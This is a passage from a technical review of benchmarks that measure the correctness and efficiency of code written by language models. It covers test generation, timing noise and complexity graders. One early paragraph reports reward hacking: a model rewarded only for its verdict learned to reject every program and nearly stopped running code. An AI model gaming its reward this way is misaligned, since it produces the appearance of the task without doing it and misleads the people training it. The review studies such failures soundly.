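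The training reward depends mainly on that check. If Arbiter rejects a program that the official judge also rejects, it earns 0.05 for the verdict, 0.05 if its generator runs, 0.10 if the input is valid, 0.75 if the input makes the program fail and 0.05 for naming the right kind of failure. Deng and colleagues had also tried rewarding the verdict alone. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, a model could earn a high reward by rejecting every program. In that run, the training reward rose while accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model almost stopped running code.

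Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) to test Arbiter on both good and bad programs. It contains 900 C++ programs that five language models and five people wrote for 39 problems. A third of the programs passed the official tests. One, submission 912773, scored the full 100 points on *Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples*, a problem from the contest's top division in which each cow has a strategy for a game.

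The program's main algorithm is sound, but afterwards, for each group of c cows that share a strategy, the program adds up the whole numbers below c² one at a time. Arbiter first compared the program with a brute-force solver on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answers. It then identified this loop and put all 200,000 cows in one group, which makes the loop take 200,000² = 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. The correct output is zero because identical cows always tie. The judge confirmed that the input was valid and that the program exceeded the time limit.

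At a billion additions per second, the loop would take 40 seconds. If the same 200,000 cows were spread over 20,000 groups of ten, the loop would take only two million steps. A test of the maximum size therefore catches this program only if a large share of the cows are identical. The input that exposes the slowness is about 1.2 million characters long, but a four-line Python program can print it.

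Timeouts made up between 11.8% and 29.9% of Arbiter's successful breaks, depending on the set of programs, with the highest share on the harder USACO problems. Most of the other breaks were wrong answers. These figures partly reflect which faults Arbiter is good at finding, so the share of slow programs among all faulty ones may differ.

A valid breaking input proves that a program fails under that judge's rules, even if it passed the official tests. In submission 912773, the loop shows that the running time is quadratic in the size of the group, which the timeout alone does not show.

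Failing to find an input that breaks a program doesn't show that the program is correct. All 1,046 programs in the harder UOJ set are faulty, yet Arbiter broke only 50.7% of them with one attempt each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model that Deng and colleagues tested, broke 77.0% and missed the breaking inputs that existed for the other 23%. More attempts help. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke 44% of the set with one attempt per program. With up to a hundred attempts, it broke 93 of a sample of 100, although the other seven were also faulty.

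Arbiter's favourable verdicts need the same caution. On the harder USACO problems, about one in six of the programs it accepted was faulty.

### Correct programs that fail the tests

Adding harder tests to a suite can also make it reject more good programs. Zhou and colleagues measured how often tests wrongly accept and wrongly reject programs on 7,538 problems, using 26 human submissions per problem, half of them officially correct.

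| Test suite | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

CodeContests+ is a 2025 successor to CodeContests in which programs generate the tests. Here too, "incorrect" includes programs that are too slow. Every suite rejected correct programs at a higher rate than it accepted incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues say invalid inputs are often the reason.

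Mutation can create an invalid test that fails a correct program. Suppose a pair-sum test has N = 3 and the list 1, 2, 3, and a random change raises N to 4. A Python program that reads the whole list and ignores N still prints 11, but one that looks up N numbers one by one crashes on the fourth. Both programs are correct on every valid input. If all 30 trusted programs worked like the first, the invalid test would stay in the suite and the second program would fail it.

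CodeContests looks stricter than it is because it rejects so many correct programs. A suite that rejected everything would accept no incorrect programs. Precision calculated from the table is between 86% and 88% for CodeContests, TACO and HardTests, which fits He and colleagues' finding that the three differ little on human submissions. However, He and colleagues found that HardTests passes 93.0% of correct human programs, while its recall calculated from the table is 74.2%. The two studies used different problems and submissions, which may explain some of the gap.

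The main way to keep out invalid inputs is to use a *validator*, a program that checks each input against the rules in the problem statement. Since a validator written by a model can be wrong, Zhou and colleagues have the model write three. The model also writes 40 trial inputs, 10 valid and 30 that narrowly break a rule, and they use the validator that classifies the most correctly. On the 720 recent problems, their suite rejected only 1.2% of correct programs, although that experiment used a newer model and different submissions from the experiment in the table.

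A valid input can still be unfair if the time limit is too tight for it. Fu and colleagues guard against this by running two trusted solutions on every input under the problem's own time and memory limits, and they keep the input only if both finish and agree. This protects good programs, but it depends on the trusted solutions being fast. Fu and colleagues check those solutions with the tests that came with the problems, some of them from CodeContests, and slow programs often pass such tests. If one of the two is a slow positive, it will time out on a good stress test, and the procedure will discard an input that the suite needs to catch slow programs.

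Verdicts near the time limit also depend on the machine. Xu and colleagues reran old UOJ submissions that had exceeded the limit and excluded from the benchmark those that passed on the site's newer hardware, so the 1,046 programs omit some that were originally too slow. Deng and colleagues judged each accepted program in USACO-Judge several times to make sure that ordinary variation in running time did not change its verdict.

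## Benchmarks that compare running times

A contest judge with a two-second limit gives the same verdict to a program that takes 0.1 seconds and one that takes 1.9. From 2024 on, several research groups built benchmarks that score programs by their running time. These benchmarks run a model's program on functional tests and discard it if any output is wrong. If it passes every test, they time it and compare its time with that of a reference solution to the same problem. The score is the average of these comparisons over all the problems.

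Checking correctness first matters because wrong programs can be very fast. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?*, show this with two ways of checking whether a number is prime. One tries possible divisors in turn, which is correct but slow. The other, the Fermat test, is fast but wrongly accepts a few composite numbers. On a scale where 1 means as fast as the reference, the correct program scored 0.91 and the wrong one 1.25 on random test inputs. On inputs an expert designed to include rare exceptions and worst cases, the correct program scored 0.17 and the wrong one 0.00.

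### From EffiBench to COFFE

*EffiBench* (2024) takes 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Its references are solutions that users posted on the site's forum after LeetCode had accepted them, according to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined EffiBench and three other benchmarks. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that EffiBench covers 42 models, whose programs were generally slower than the references. When the same procedure was applied to extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the models' programs ran about as fast as the references and sometimes faster.

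Mercury, also from 2024, uses 256 LeetCode problems. Its score, called Beyond, depends on where a program's running time falls among those of many past submissions for the same problem. EvalPerf, from the same year, has 118 problems from HumanEval and MBPP and adds inputs that take a long time to process. It found that "the scaling law fails to account for code efficiency", meaning that larger models did not reliably write faster programs. COFFE (2025) also generates stress tests, but it counts the instructions a processor executes instead of measuring seconds.

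ENAMEL, built by Qiu and colleagues, is the benchmark most focused on algorithms. It uses 142 of HumanEval's 164 problems, leaving out those that take constant time. A human expert wrote a fast reference solution for each problem and strengthened the test generators where a problem had special cases or bad worst cases. The tests are divided into levels with increasingly large inputs. For computing the n-th Fibonacci number, the smallest level stops at n = 10, where even a naive recursive program that makes exponentially many calls can pass. The next stops at 30, which the ordinary linear loop can handle. The last two go up to 9,000 and 10,000 and require methods that take a logarithmic number of steps.

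The evaluator stops any program that runs for more than twice the reference's longest time, so the program's full running time is unknown. If the reference takes one second and a benchmark records a stopped program's time as the two-second limit, a program that would have run for an hour counts as half as fast as the reference. ENAMEL instead gives a stopped program zero for that level and all larger ones. When Qiu and colleagues scored the same programs by a plain speed ratio, two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, moved ahead of GPT-4.

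In ENAMEL's 2024 test of 30 models, GPT-4 passed the functional tests on 83.1% of the problems, but its efficiency score (eff@1, which counts wrong programs as zero) was only 0.454. HumanEval's own reference solutions scored 0.455. A benchmark that used those solutions as its standard would therefore have rated GPT-4 about as efficient as human programmers, but both scored far below the expert solutions that ENAMEL uses as its standard.

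The shortfall was larger where the choice of algorithm mattered most. On 20 problems for which the best algorithm has a much lower time complexity than the obvious one, Llama 3 70B had a pass rate of 66.0% and an efficiency score of 0.246, so its correct programs averaged about 0.37. On 75 problems where efficiency depends mainly on the implementation, its correct programs averaged about 0.51.

### More languages, libraries and memory

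Most early benchmarks cover only Python. Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go in *EffiBench-X*, which uses contest problems and solutions by human experts. The most efficient model they tested reached about 62% of the experts' efficiency on average. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that the gaps were larger in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

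Very different results can produce the same average, such as 62%. If efficiency means the expert's time divided by the model's, a model would score about 62% if every program took 1.6 times as long as the expert's. Another model would also score about 62% if 62 programs in 100 matched the expert's and the other 38 were hopelessly slow, but only this second model would have a serious problem with algorithms.

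COMPASS, also from 2025, uses a much larger set of human solutions. It has 393,150 submissions for 50 problems from Codility, a company that runs programming tests and contests. Researchers can therefore see how a model's program ranks among the programs people wrote, instead of relying on one chosen expert's solution.

*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers data science rather than contest problems, so its programs rely heavily on libraries such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers started from 17,257 Stack Overflow posts that asked about speed. Language models filtered these posts and turned the best into tasks, and two of the researchers wrote reference solutions. The resulting 1,000 tasks have an average of about 27 correctness tests and 12 stress tests each. A program fails if it takes more than five seconds on any test.

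The efficiency score places each correct program on a logarithmic scale between the slowest and the fastest known solutions. On a typical task, the slowest takes 14.5 times as long as the fastest, so a program that scores 50% takes about 3.8 times as long as the fastest. The table gives results for some of the 16 models, with efficiency averaged over solved tasks only.

| Author of the programs | Tasks solved | Efficiency on solved tasks |
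|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.2% | 73.6% |
| Human reference | – | 86.6% |

Kimi-K2.5 has the highest efficiency of any model, although it solved far fewer tasks than GPT-5.4. It may not write faster code for the same tasks, because its average covers only 402 tasks and it may have failed on many where an efficient solution is hard to find. DeepSeek-V3.2's result is harder to explain this way, because it solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.4-mini but its correct programs were clearly slower.

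Memory gets less attention than time, but *BEST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both. Its 440 tasks are split into subtasks with different difficulty levels and resource limits. Since a program can often save time by using more memory, experts wrote several reference solutions with different trade-offs between the two. Many of the 50 models tested struggled to write efficient code, and they were especially weak at saving memory. The combined score, dual@k, covers both time and memory. Because it sets resource limits, *BEST* is closer to contest judging than a benchmark that reports only relative speed.

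### Noise and repeated runs

A program's running time varies slightly from run to run, even on the same machine. The operating system may interrupt the program, other programs may compete for the processor, and the data it needs may not already be in the fast cache. Le and colleagues say that performance engineers commonly recommend at least 30 runs for a comparison. EffiBench and Mercury time each program once, EvalPerf five times and ENAMEL six. DSEffi-Bench uses three timed runs after a warm-up.

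Noise matters most when the differences are small. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Islam and colleagues that timed programs from 20 models on 298 LeetCode problems that all of them had solved. The human references took 74.16 milliseconds on average and DeepSeek-V3's programs took 75.64, a difference of 2%. GPT-4 Turbo's programs took 147.95 milliseconds, about twice the human average, which is much harder to attribute to noise.

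Choosing the fastest of many submissions makes the problem worse, because some will look fast only by chance. In Mercury's task 509, a "faster" solution differs from the slower one only in the order of its conditions and its use of `elif`. Le and colleagues ran both versions 30 times and found no significant difference (p = 0.18).

Repeated runs make small differences in running time easier to detect, but only if the inputs produce a difference. If two programs both process a six-element list in about a microsecond, 30 runs measure those times more precisely without showing whether either program is slow on longer lists.

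### Are the faster solutions faster?

In July 2026, Le and colleagues tested whether four benchmarks could detect expected speed differences between their own solutions. For each of 1,538 tasks in EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury, they took a standard solution and a "performant" one that should be faster, and ran each program 30 times on an otherwise idle desktop computer.

They then applied a Mann–Whitney U test to each task. The test compares every run of one program with every run of the other, 900 pairs in all, to check whether the supposedly faster program was faster in more pairs than chance would explain. This was true for only 94 tasks, or 6.11%.

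The remaining 1,444 tasks are not all ties. The test was one-sided, so a task also counted as non-significant if the "performant" program was clearly slower than the standard one. So did any task on which either program ran for more than 300 seconds. If only the standard program ran that long, the "performant" one may have been much faster. Le and colleagues describe the programs in these tasks as statistically indistinguishable, but a one-sided test cannot show that.

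Many of the "performant" programs may well have been slower. When two programs are equally fast, such a test still gives a significant difference about one time in 20. With 30 runs each, most of these false positives would have effect sizes that Le and colleagues class as small or medium. More than a thousand equally fast pairs should produce dozens of results like this, but only two of the 94 significant results had effects that small. This would make sense if many of the programs were slower, because slower programs almost never pass a test for being faster, but it could also mean that the runs were not independent.

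EffiBench makes this explanation more plausible. It supplied 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks, and its "performant" programs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model. EffiBench had found that models mostly write slower code than its human references, so GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom beat them, as expected. But leaving EffiBench out raises the overall rate only slightly, to 38 of 538 tasks, or 7.1%.

Le and colleagues measured effect size with Cliff's delta, which is the share of the 900 pairs that one program wins minus the share it loses. A program that is 1% faster in every pair gets the maximum value of 1, so a "large" effect means the program is consistently faster, but not necessarily much faster. On the tasks with significant differences, the average improvement ranged from 6.6% to 27.1%, depending on the benchmark.

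### Twenty triples or fifteen pairs

To find out why so few differences appeared, two of the researchers read the code for 308 of the 1,444 tasks with no significant difference in running time. In 99, the second program had no change that would meaningfully affect speed. Of these, 80 only rearranged or renamed parts of the code, 4 replaced code with an equivalent built-in function, and 15 were identical to the standard solution. The other 209 had a change that could plausibly make the program faster, usually a different algorithm and sometimes a different data structure, but the tests had not exposed its effect.

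HumanEval's problem 40 is the clearest example. The program must say whether a list contains three elements that add up to zero. The standard solution tries every triple and takes O(n³) time. The faster one goes through pairs and remembers which third number would complete each of them:

```python
def zero_triple(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        wanted = set()
        for y in a[i + 1:]:
            if y in wanted:
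                return True
            wanted.add(-a[i] - y)
    return False
```

This method takes O(n²) expected time. The longest list in the tests has six elements, which form 20 triples and 15 pairs. Handling a pair takes more work because of the set, so a timer would detect almost no difference between the programs. A list of 1,000 elements has about 166 million triples but only about 500,000 pairs. The list must also contain no solution, as with 1,000 positive numbers, because both programs stop as soon as they find one.

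Le and colleagues then had language models write harder tests for the remaining 1,345 tasks. One agent wrote ten tests per task, and the researchers ran them on the standard solution. If a test failed, a second agent looked for the cause and a third repaired the test. They did this once with DeepSeek-V3.1 and once with GPT-4o, so the last column below gives ranges.

| Benchmark | Origin of the "performant" program | Significantly faster on the original tests | Significantly faster on the new tests |
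|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 18–20% of 882 |
| ENAMEL | Human expert | 11 of 164 (6.7%) | 59–62% of 138 |
| EvalPerf | Human optimisation | 16 of 118 (13.6%) | 38–39% of 97 |
| Mercury | Fast LeetCode submissions | 11 of 256 (4.3%) | 18–19% of 228 |
| All four | | 94 of 1,538 (6.1%) | 24–25% of 1,345 |

COFFE's test generation method revealed a difference on at most 2% of the 1,345 tasks. Even the new tests confirmed fewer than half of the 209 improvements that the researchers had identified by reading. Confirming some of the others may require still better inputs, and some may not be improvements at all. In at least one case, the new tests called a helper function that existed only in the standard solution, so they couldn't run on the faster program.

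The new tests also changed the results for language models. On the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a significantly faster program than the standard solution on 150 of the 1,538 tasks. On the new tests it did so on 680 or 698, depending on which model wrote the tests. GPT-4o-mini's count rose from 96 to about 400. These figures may favour the models somewhat, because the test-writing agent saw the standard solution and was told to make inefficient code run longer. It could therefore target weaknesses in that solution, but no one targeted those in the models' programs. The one-sided statistical test also doesn't measure how often the models' programs were slower.

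### Which tests ENAMEL's programs faced

The result for ENAMEL is odd, since Qiu and colleagues designed its tests to separate algorithms like the two for problem 40, which they list among their hard examples. Le and colleagues write that they used the "benchmark-provided" tests, but they most likely ran HumanEval's original small tests, not the ones from ENAMEL's generators.

Several details suggest this. Le and colleagues count 164 tasks in ENAMEL, but ENAMEL has 142 and HumanEval has 164. Their maximum of six elements is also the length of the longest list (2, 4, −5, 3, 9, 7) in HumanEval's own nine tests for problem 40, which are reproduced in *Results of Code LLama 34B on HumanEval/40* (2023). According to the instructions for *ENAMEL*, users must download the generated tests separately, so someone could easily have its reference solutions without its tests.

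ENAMEL's published results also fit this explanation. On its own tests, 34 of HumanEval's standard solutions exceeded the time limit, taking more than twice as long as the expert's slowest run. Le and colleagues found a significant difference on only 11 tasks. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because an exponential program could have run past 300 seconds and been counted as non-significant.

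If this is right, the 6.7% describes ENAMEL's reference solutions on HumanEval's tests. It is good evidence that those tests can't measure efficiency, but it doesn't show how well ENAMEL works as designed. The results on the new tests are encouraging for ENAMEL, because its expert's solutions were faster far more often than the other benchmarks' solutions were on the harder inputs.

The overall finding changes less. Without ENAMEL, the share of significant differences is 83 of 1,374, or 6.0%. Even if ENAMEL's own tests had shown all 164 of its solutions to be faster, the overall share would rise only to 16.1%.

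EvalPerf may have the same problem. Le and colleagues say that one of its tasks, counting how often each item appears in a nested list, has only small test inputs, although EvalPerf is meant to supply inputs that require heavy computation. The case against Mercury and EffiBench is stronger, but for EffiBench it depends partly on programs written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What a speed ratio cannot show

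Better inputs and more runs would make the ratios more accurate, but neither a ratio at one input size nor a single timeout can show whether a program is slower because of a worse complexity class or a larger constant factor.

One of the differences that Le and colleagues uncovered is between two programs in the same complexity class. EffiBench's task 3 asks for the length of the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character. The standard solution moves a window along the string and drops characters from its left end one at a time, while the faster program moves the left end directly to the correct position. Both programs are linear, since even the standard one adds and removes each character at most once. The difference was not significant on the original inputs, which were at most ten characters long, but it became visible on strings of up to a million characters. The results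 don't distinguish this task from one where the faster program is in a better complexity class.

A program can also get a very low efficiency score even when its algorithm has the best possible time complexity. ENAMEL's problem 98 asks for the number of uppercase vowels at even positions in a string. A simple loop takes linear time, which is the best possible in general because a program has to look at the characters. The expert's version uses a built-in Python function that is much faster. Averaged over the models, the pass rate on this problem was 0.50 and the efficiency score was 0.03.

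The opposite error occurs when the reference solution scales poorly. HumanEval's problem 10 asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The standard solution in an improved version of HumanEval still takes quadratic time, while ENAMEL's expert found a linear-time one. A model's quadratic program would look efficient when compared with that standard solution.

Gong and colleagues sorted the reasons for slow data science programs into five categories by hand and attributed 79.1% of the shortfalls to something other than algorithmic complexity, such as looping in Python where a library could process a whole array at once. In Pandas, passing a small Python function to each group of rows can take ten times as long as calling the equivalent built-in operation. Such differences matter to anyone paying for computing time, but they are poor evidence about whether a model would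 meet an O(n log n) requirement.

ENAMEL's levels partly measure how running time grows, but its final score combines them into one number. Its time limit is also strict. A program scores zero on any level where it takes more than twice the reference's longest time across all levels, even if the program is in the right complexity class.

In repository-level benchmarks such as SWE-Perf and GSO, a model has to speed up existing code within a whole software project. A successful patch may replace a quadratic algorithm, but it may equally store a result for reuse, avoid some file access or call a faster library function. A measured speed-up therefore doesn't show whether the patch changed the program's complexity class. Le and colleagues point out that slowness in large systems often comes from interactions between components, which tests of single functions miss. This makes repository-level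 benchmarks useful for judging practical optimisation skill.

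## How graders infer a program's complexity class, and how often they err

A speed ratio doesn't determine a program's complexity class, so some researchers have built *complexity graders*, procedures that decide whether a program meets a complexity requirement. A grader makes a *false-optimal error* when it accepts a program that misses the requirement, and a *false-suboptimal error* when it rejects one that meets it. How often each error occurs depends on whether the grader relies on timings, the code, a language model's judgment or a proof.

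### Fitting curves to timings

The BigO(Bench) grader uses only measurements. Chambon and colleagues run a Python program on larger and larger inputs and look for the curve that best fits its runtime or memory use.

A contest program reads its input as one block of text, such as a 3 followed by the list 1, 2, 3. To enlarge this input, the grader must change the 3 as well as lengthen the list. For each problem, a language model therefore writes a small Python class that splits the text into named variables and can join them again. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of five models at this task, wrote a working class for 58.1% of problems within ten attempts, and further passes with other example solutions raised the share to 82%. If no class works, the grader can't handle any solution to that problem. The class also limits which complexities the grader can return. For example, if it stores a whole graph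 as one variable, the grader cannot return O(n + m).

The grader then does the following:

1. Enlarge the variables separately and together, by several methods, up to about 3,000 times their original size.
2. Run the program ten times on each input in a sandbox, recording time and memory.
3. Keep the shortest time for each input, since interruptions can only add time. (If the resulting curve sometimes falls as inputs grow, use another way of combining the runs.)
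4. For each candidate class, find the coefficients that fit the measurements with the smallest squared error, allowing no negative coefficients.
5. Add a penalty that is larger for more complicated classes, and choose the class with the lowest total.
6. Combine the results from the different ways of enlarging the input into one label.

A simplified version of step 4 shows how the fit works. Suppose the double loop for the pair sum takes 50 nanoseconds per product. The table gives the loop's running time in milliseconds and the closest fit for each of three candidate curves, each with a single coefficient c.

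| n | Measured | c·n | c·n log₂ n | c·n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 172 | 137 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 344 | 302 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 688 | 659 | 400 |
| 8,000 | 1,600 | 1,376 | 1,427 | 1,600 |

The quadratic curve fits best by a wide margin. A straight line would fit much better than the one in the table if it could start below zero, but the best such line implies a startup time of minus 337 milliseconds. Ruling out negative coefficients prevents this. The penalty in step 5 is needed because adding a term never makes a fit worse, so a·n² + b·n fits any set of timings at least as well as a·n² alone.

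The inferred class always comes from a fixed list of curves and their sums and products. The list has a cubic curve, for example, but nothing for n³/log n, so a program that grows at that rate gets the nearest available class.

### What the label describes

The label is meant to be the tightest bound on the worst case, because otherwise O(n!) would be a correct answer for almost any program.

The label also reflects what the Python interpreter does, so it may differ from the algorithm's textbook running time. Breadth-first search visits a graph's vertices in the order it found them, and textbooks give its running time as O(n + m). But if the program keeps the waiting vertices in a Python list and removes the next one with `queue.pop(0)`, Python shifts every remaining element each time, and the search takes O(n² + m). Someone who recognises the algorithm and gives the textbook answer will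 disagree with the grader's label, which is correct for this program.

Some disagreements are about definitions. The grader measures the size of a whole number by its value, so a loop from 1 to n is linear. Complexity theorists usually measure it by the number of digits, which makes the same loop exponential. For memory, the grader counts the peak allocated during the run, excluding the input.

### How often people agree with the label

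Chambon and colleagues compared the labels with a human reviewer's on 125 solutions for time and 125 for memory. The labels matched the reviewer's in 84% of cases for time (95% interval 77.6% to 90.4%) and 82% for memory (75.2% to 88.8%). The project page for the benchmark's first version gave 92% for time and 84% for memory. Agreement on time was also 84% on the harder problems.

These figures come from solutions in the benchmark's test sets, from which the researchers had already removed rare labels, unlikely combinations of code and class, and programs whose label changed between runs, so the 84% may be too high for unfiltered programs. People wrote all of these solutions, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for programs written by models.

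Before filtering for stability, the researchers also ran the grader 20 times on each of about 10,000 solutions. Self-consistency was 91.9% for time and 89.1% for memory. If those rates carried over to the reviewed sample, noise would explain only part of the 16% disagreement, and the rest would come from mistakes the grader makes every time or mistakes by the reviewer.

The comparison doesn't show in which direction the labels were wrong, so the 16% is neither a false-optimal nor a false-suboptimal rate. Some wrong labels also don't affect the grade. A linear program labelled O(n log n) fails an O(n) requirement but still passes an O(n log n) one.

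The inferred complexity class depends heavily on the fitting settings. Chambon and colleagues refitted the timings of the 640 solutions in the time test set, changing one setting at a time. The fit normally discards the first measurement, which includes the interpreter's warm-up. When they kept it, only 60.2% of the labels stayed the same. When they kept terms that contribute almost nothing, such as a tiny n term beside a large n² term, 78.9% stayed the same. These figures measure agreement with the labels from the original settings, so they show how sensitive the labels are but don't establish that another setting would be less accurate.

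For a fixed computing budget, covering a wide range of input sizes mattered far more than repeating runs. One run per input over the full range reproduced 96.6% of the labels with a tenth of the usual computation. Ten runs per input, with inputs at most 32 times their original size, used about the same amount of computation and reproduced 44.4%.

The grader sometimes returns no label. For 4.5% of problems, it fails on more than 90% of the solutions. A program that crashes as soon as it starts gets the label O(1), so a complexity label means little unless the program has passed its functional tests.

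### Whether wrong labels change the ranking of models

A grader that is wrong about individual programs may still rank models correctly. Chambon and colleagues tested this on a task in which models had to name the complexity class of an existing program. When they replaced 15% of the correct time-complexity labels with random ones, every model's score fell by between 13.7% and 14.3% of its value. None of the 45 pairs of models changed order, because every model was graded against the same wrong labels.

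The result was different for memory when the corruption moved labels one class lower, for example from O(n) to O(1). Nine of 66 model pairs swapped order. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5.0% while the other models' scores fell, because 59.7% of its mistakes had been exactly one class too low, and many of these matched the corrupted labels. Shared label errors do not cancel out when comparing models if they match the mistakes one model tends to make.

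For another task, in which models had to write programs in a requested complexity class, the researchers simulated grader errors by flipping verdicts independently for each model. At a 3% flip rate, about how often repeated runs had disagreed on Gemma 3 27B's code, at most two of 66 pairs of models changed order. At 15%, at most three did. Chambon and colleagues add that a systematic misreading would affect all models equally because they share a grader. This is true only if all the models write the misread kind of code equally often. If the grader misreads hash tables and one model uses them twice as often as another, the error mainly affects the first model. The simulation couldn't detect this because it flipped verdicts at the same rate for every model.

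### Reading the code as well

*ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) combines timing with two checks of the code. Each problem comes with a target complexity class, a list of complexities that are too high, and tags for the algorithms a solution should and should not use, so the grader does not have to name a class.

The first check parses a Python or C++ program into a *syntax tree*, a diagram of its loops, calls and expressions. It estimates running time from how loops over the input are nested and how the program recurses, and memory use from the sizes of arrays and tables. For instance, a loop over N items inside a loop over Q queries suggests O(NQ) time.

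The tag check looks for the structure of particular algorithms. A program earns the tag `lazy_segment_tree` if it has recursive functions for querying or updating a range and passes on postponed updates before each recursive call. (A segment tree stores the totals or maxima of blocks of a list, so that a program can change or query a whole range in O(log n) steps.)

The timing check runs the program on inputs of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 32,000 items. It takes the median of five runs at each size and fits

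T(n) = c·n^α·(log n)^γ.

The program is too slow if the fitted α exceeds the target exponent by more than 0.15. To count as optimal in time, a program must be correct and pass all three checks. If the evidence is incomplete, the verdict is "uncertain" and the program gets no credit.

The timing fit is sensitive to noise because log log n is almost linear in log n between 1,000 and 32,000 items, so a higher α with a lower γ produces nearly the same curve. If each median has an independent random error of about 5%, the standard error of α is 0.29, almost twice the tolerance. A perfectly linear program would then fail an O(n) target about 30% of the time. Fixing γ at the target class's value would reduce the standard error to less than 0.02.

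### What the validation of AlgoBench's grader supports

Song and colleagues tested the grader on 280 programs with known labels. Of these, 80 were optimal reference solutions, 80 used the old algorithm that the problem was designed to defeat, 60 were brute-force programs and 60 came from language models.

| Checks used | False-optimal | False-suboptimal | Uncertain | Agreement | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
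| Syntax tree | 5.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 86.9% | 100.0% |
| Timing | 9.2% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 74.5% | 100.0% |
| Syntax tree and tags | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 89.2% | 100.5% |
| All three | 2.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 91.8% | 103.9% |

Each of the first two rows adds up to 100%, so the columns appear to be shares of all 280 programs. In that case the last row can't be right, because its figures correspond to 6, 10, 18 and 257 programs, a total of 291. If the first three figures are correct, agreement was 87.9%. The same calculation gives 88.7% for the syntax tree and tags without timing, so adding the timing check would have slightly lowered agreement. Most of the figures in the other rows don't correspond to a whole number of programs out of 280, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

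Timing alone did worst in every column, and its agreement was at least 12 points lower than that of any combination that included reading the code. Combining all three checks produced the fewest false-optimal errors, partly because it gave more uncertain verdicts.

The sample is also easier to classify than the code the grader evaluates in practice. At least half of its programs are slow by design, and many of the rest are clean reference solutions. Only 60 programs came from models, and there is no separate error rate for them.

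### A fast program with the wrong tag

A tag check assumes that its list of structures covers the good solutions. Consider a list on which a program must repeatedly add a number to every item in a range and report the sum of a range. A segment tree with postponed updates can do this. So can a pair of *Fenwick trees*, arrays in which each entry stores the total of a block:

```python
class RangeSums:
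    def __init__(self, n):
        self.n = n
        self.a = [0] * (n + 1)
        self.b = [0] * (n + 1)

    def _put(self, i, x, y):
        while i <= self.n:
            self.a[i] += x
            self.b[i] += y
            i += i & -i

    def add(self, left, right, x):
        self._put(left, x, x * (left - 1))
        self._put(right + 1, -x, -x * right)

    def first(self, k):
        s, t, i = 0, 0, k
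        while i > 0:
            s += self.a[i]
            t += self.b[i]
            i -= i & -i
        return s * k - t
```

The list starts as all zeros and is indexed from 1. `add` adds x to every item from `left` to `right`, and `first(k)` returns the sum of the first k items, so the sum from `left` to `right` is `first(right) - first(left - 1)`. Each `while` loop takes at most 18 steps for a list of 200,000, and the program meets an O((N + Q) log N) target. But it has no recursive functions or postponed updates, so it does not earn the `lazy_segment_tree` tag under the rule as Song and colleagues state it. If the problem expects that tag, the result is a false-suboptimal error, or at best an uncertain verdict. One of their example prompts recommends a Fenwick tree as an alternative to a lazy segment tree.

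Counting nested loops can produce the same kind of error. The function below uses the same method as the standard solution to EffiBench's task 3, the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character:

```python
def longest_unique(s):
    seen, left, best = set(), 0, 0
    for c in s:
        while c in seen:
            seen.remove(s[left])
            left += 1
        seen.add(c)
        best = max(best, len(seen))
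    return best
```

The function takes linear expected time because each character enters and leaves the set at most once. But a grader that multiplies loop bounds gets O(n²), because the function has a `while` loop inside a `for` loop and either can run up to n times.

### Asking a language model

A model can read code without a fixed list of patterns, so it might recognise both of these programs as fast. In the best test of this so far, Chambon and colleagues had models name the complexity class of a human-written solution. The best of the 14 models, a version of Llama 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, was right 64.2% of the time, averaged over the classes within each problem. Always answering O(n) would have scored 39.5%. For memory, the best model scored 47.7% and the fixed answer 45.4%.

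A grader has to tell fast solutions from slow ones, and the models were worse at this than their average scores suggest. The same Llama model scored 75.4% on the fastest class for each problem, but always answering O(n), which never identifies a quadratic program, scored 68.5%. The test set has about two classes per problem, so the model's accuracy on the slower solutions must have been only a little over half. The model labelled every class of a problem correctly 41.4% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Their answers were scored against the curve-fitting grader, so some of those marked wrong were probably correct.

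More detailed instructions did not reliably help. When the prompt asked for a ten-step analysis of loops, library calls and worst-case inputs, the share of problems with every class right rose from 33.7% to 36.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. For QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the share fell from 40.3% to 31.8%.

Newer models do better on short programs, but longer ones may still defeat them. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CODEWALK*, build harder tasks by chaining existing ones together. For complexity analysis they start with 277 Python programs from CodeComplex, a collection of programs that people have labelled with their complexity classes. They feed the output of one function into the next and ask for the class of the whole chain. Here is a chain of this kind:

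```python
def pair_sums(a):
    return [x + y for x in a for y in a]

def count_equal(b):
    return sum(x == y for x in b for y in b)

def chain(a):
    return count_equal(pair_sums(a))
```

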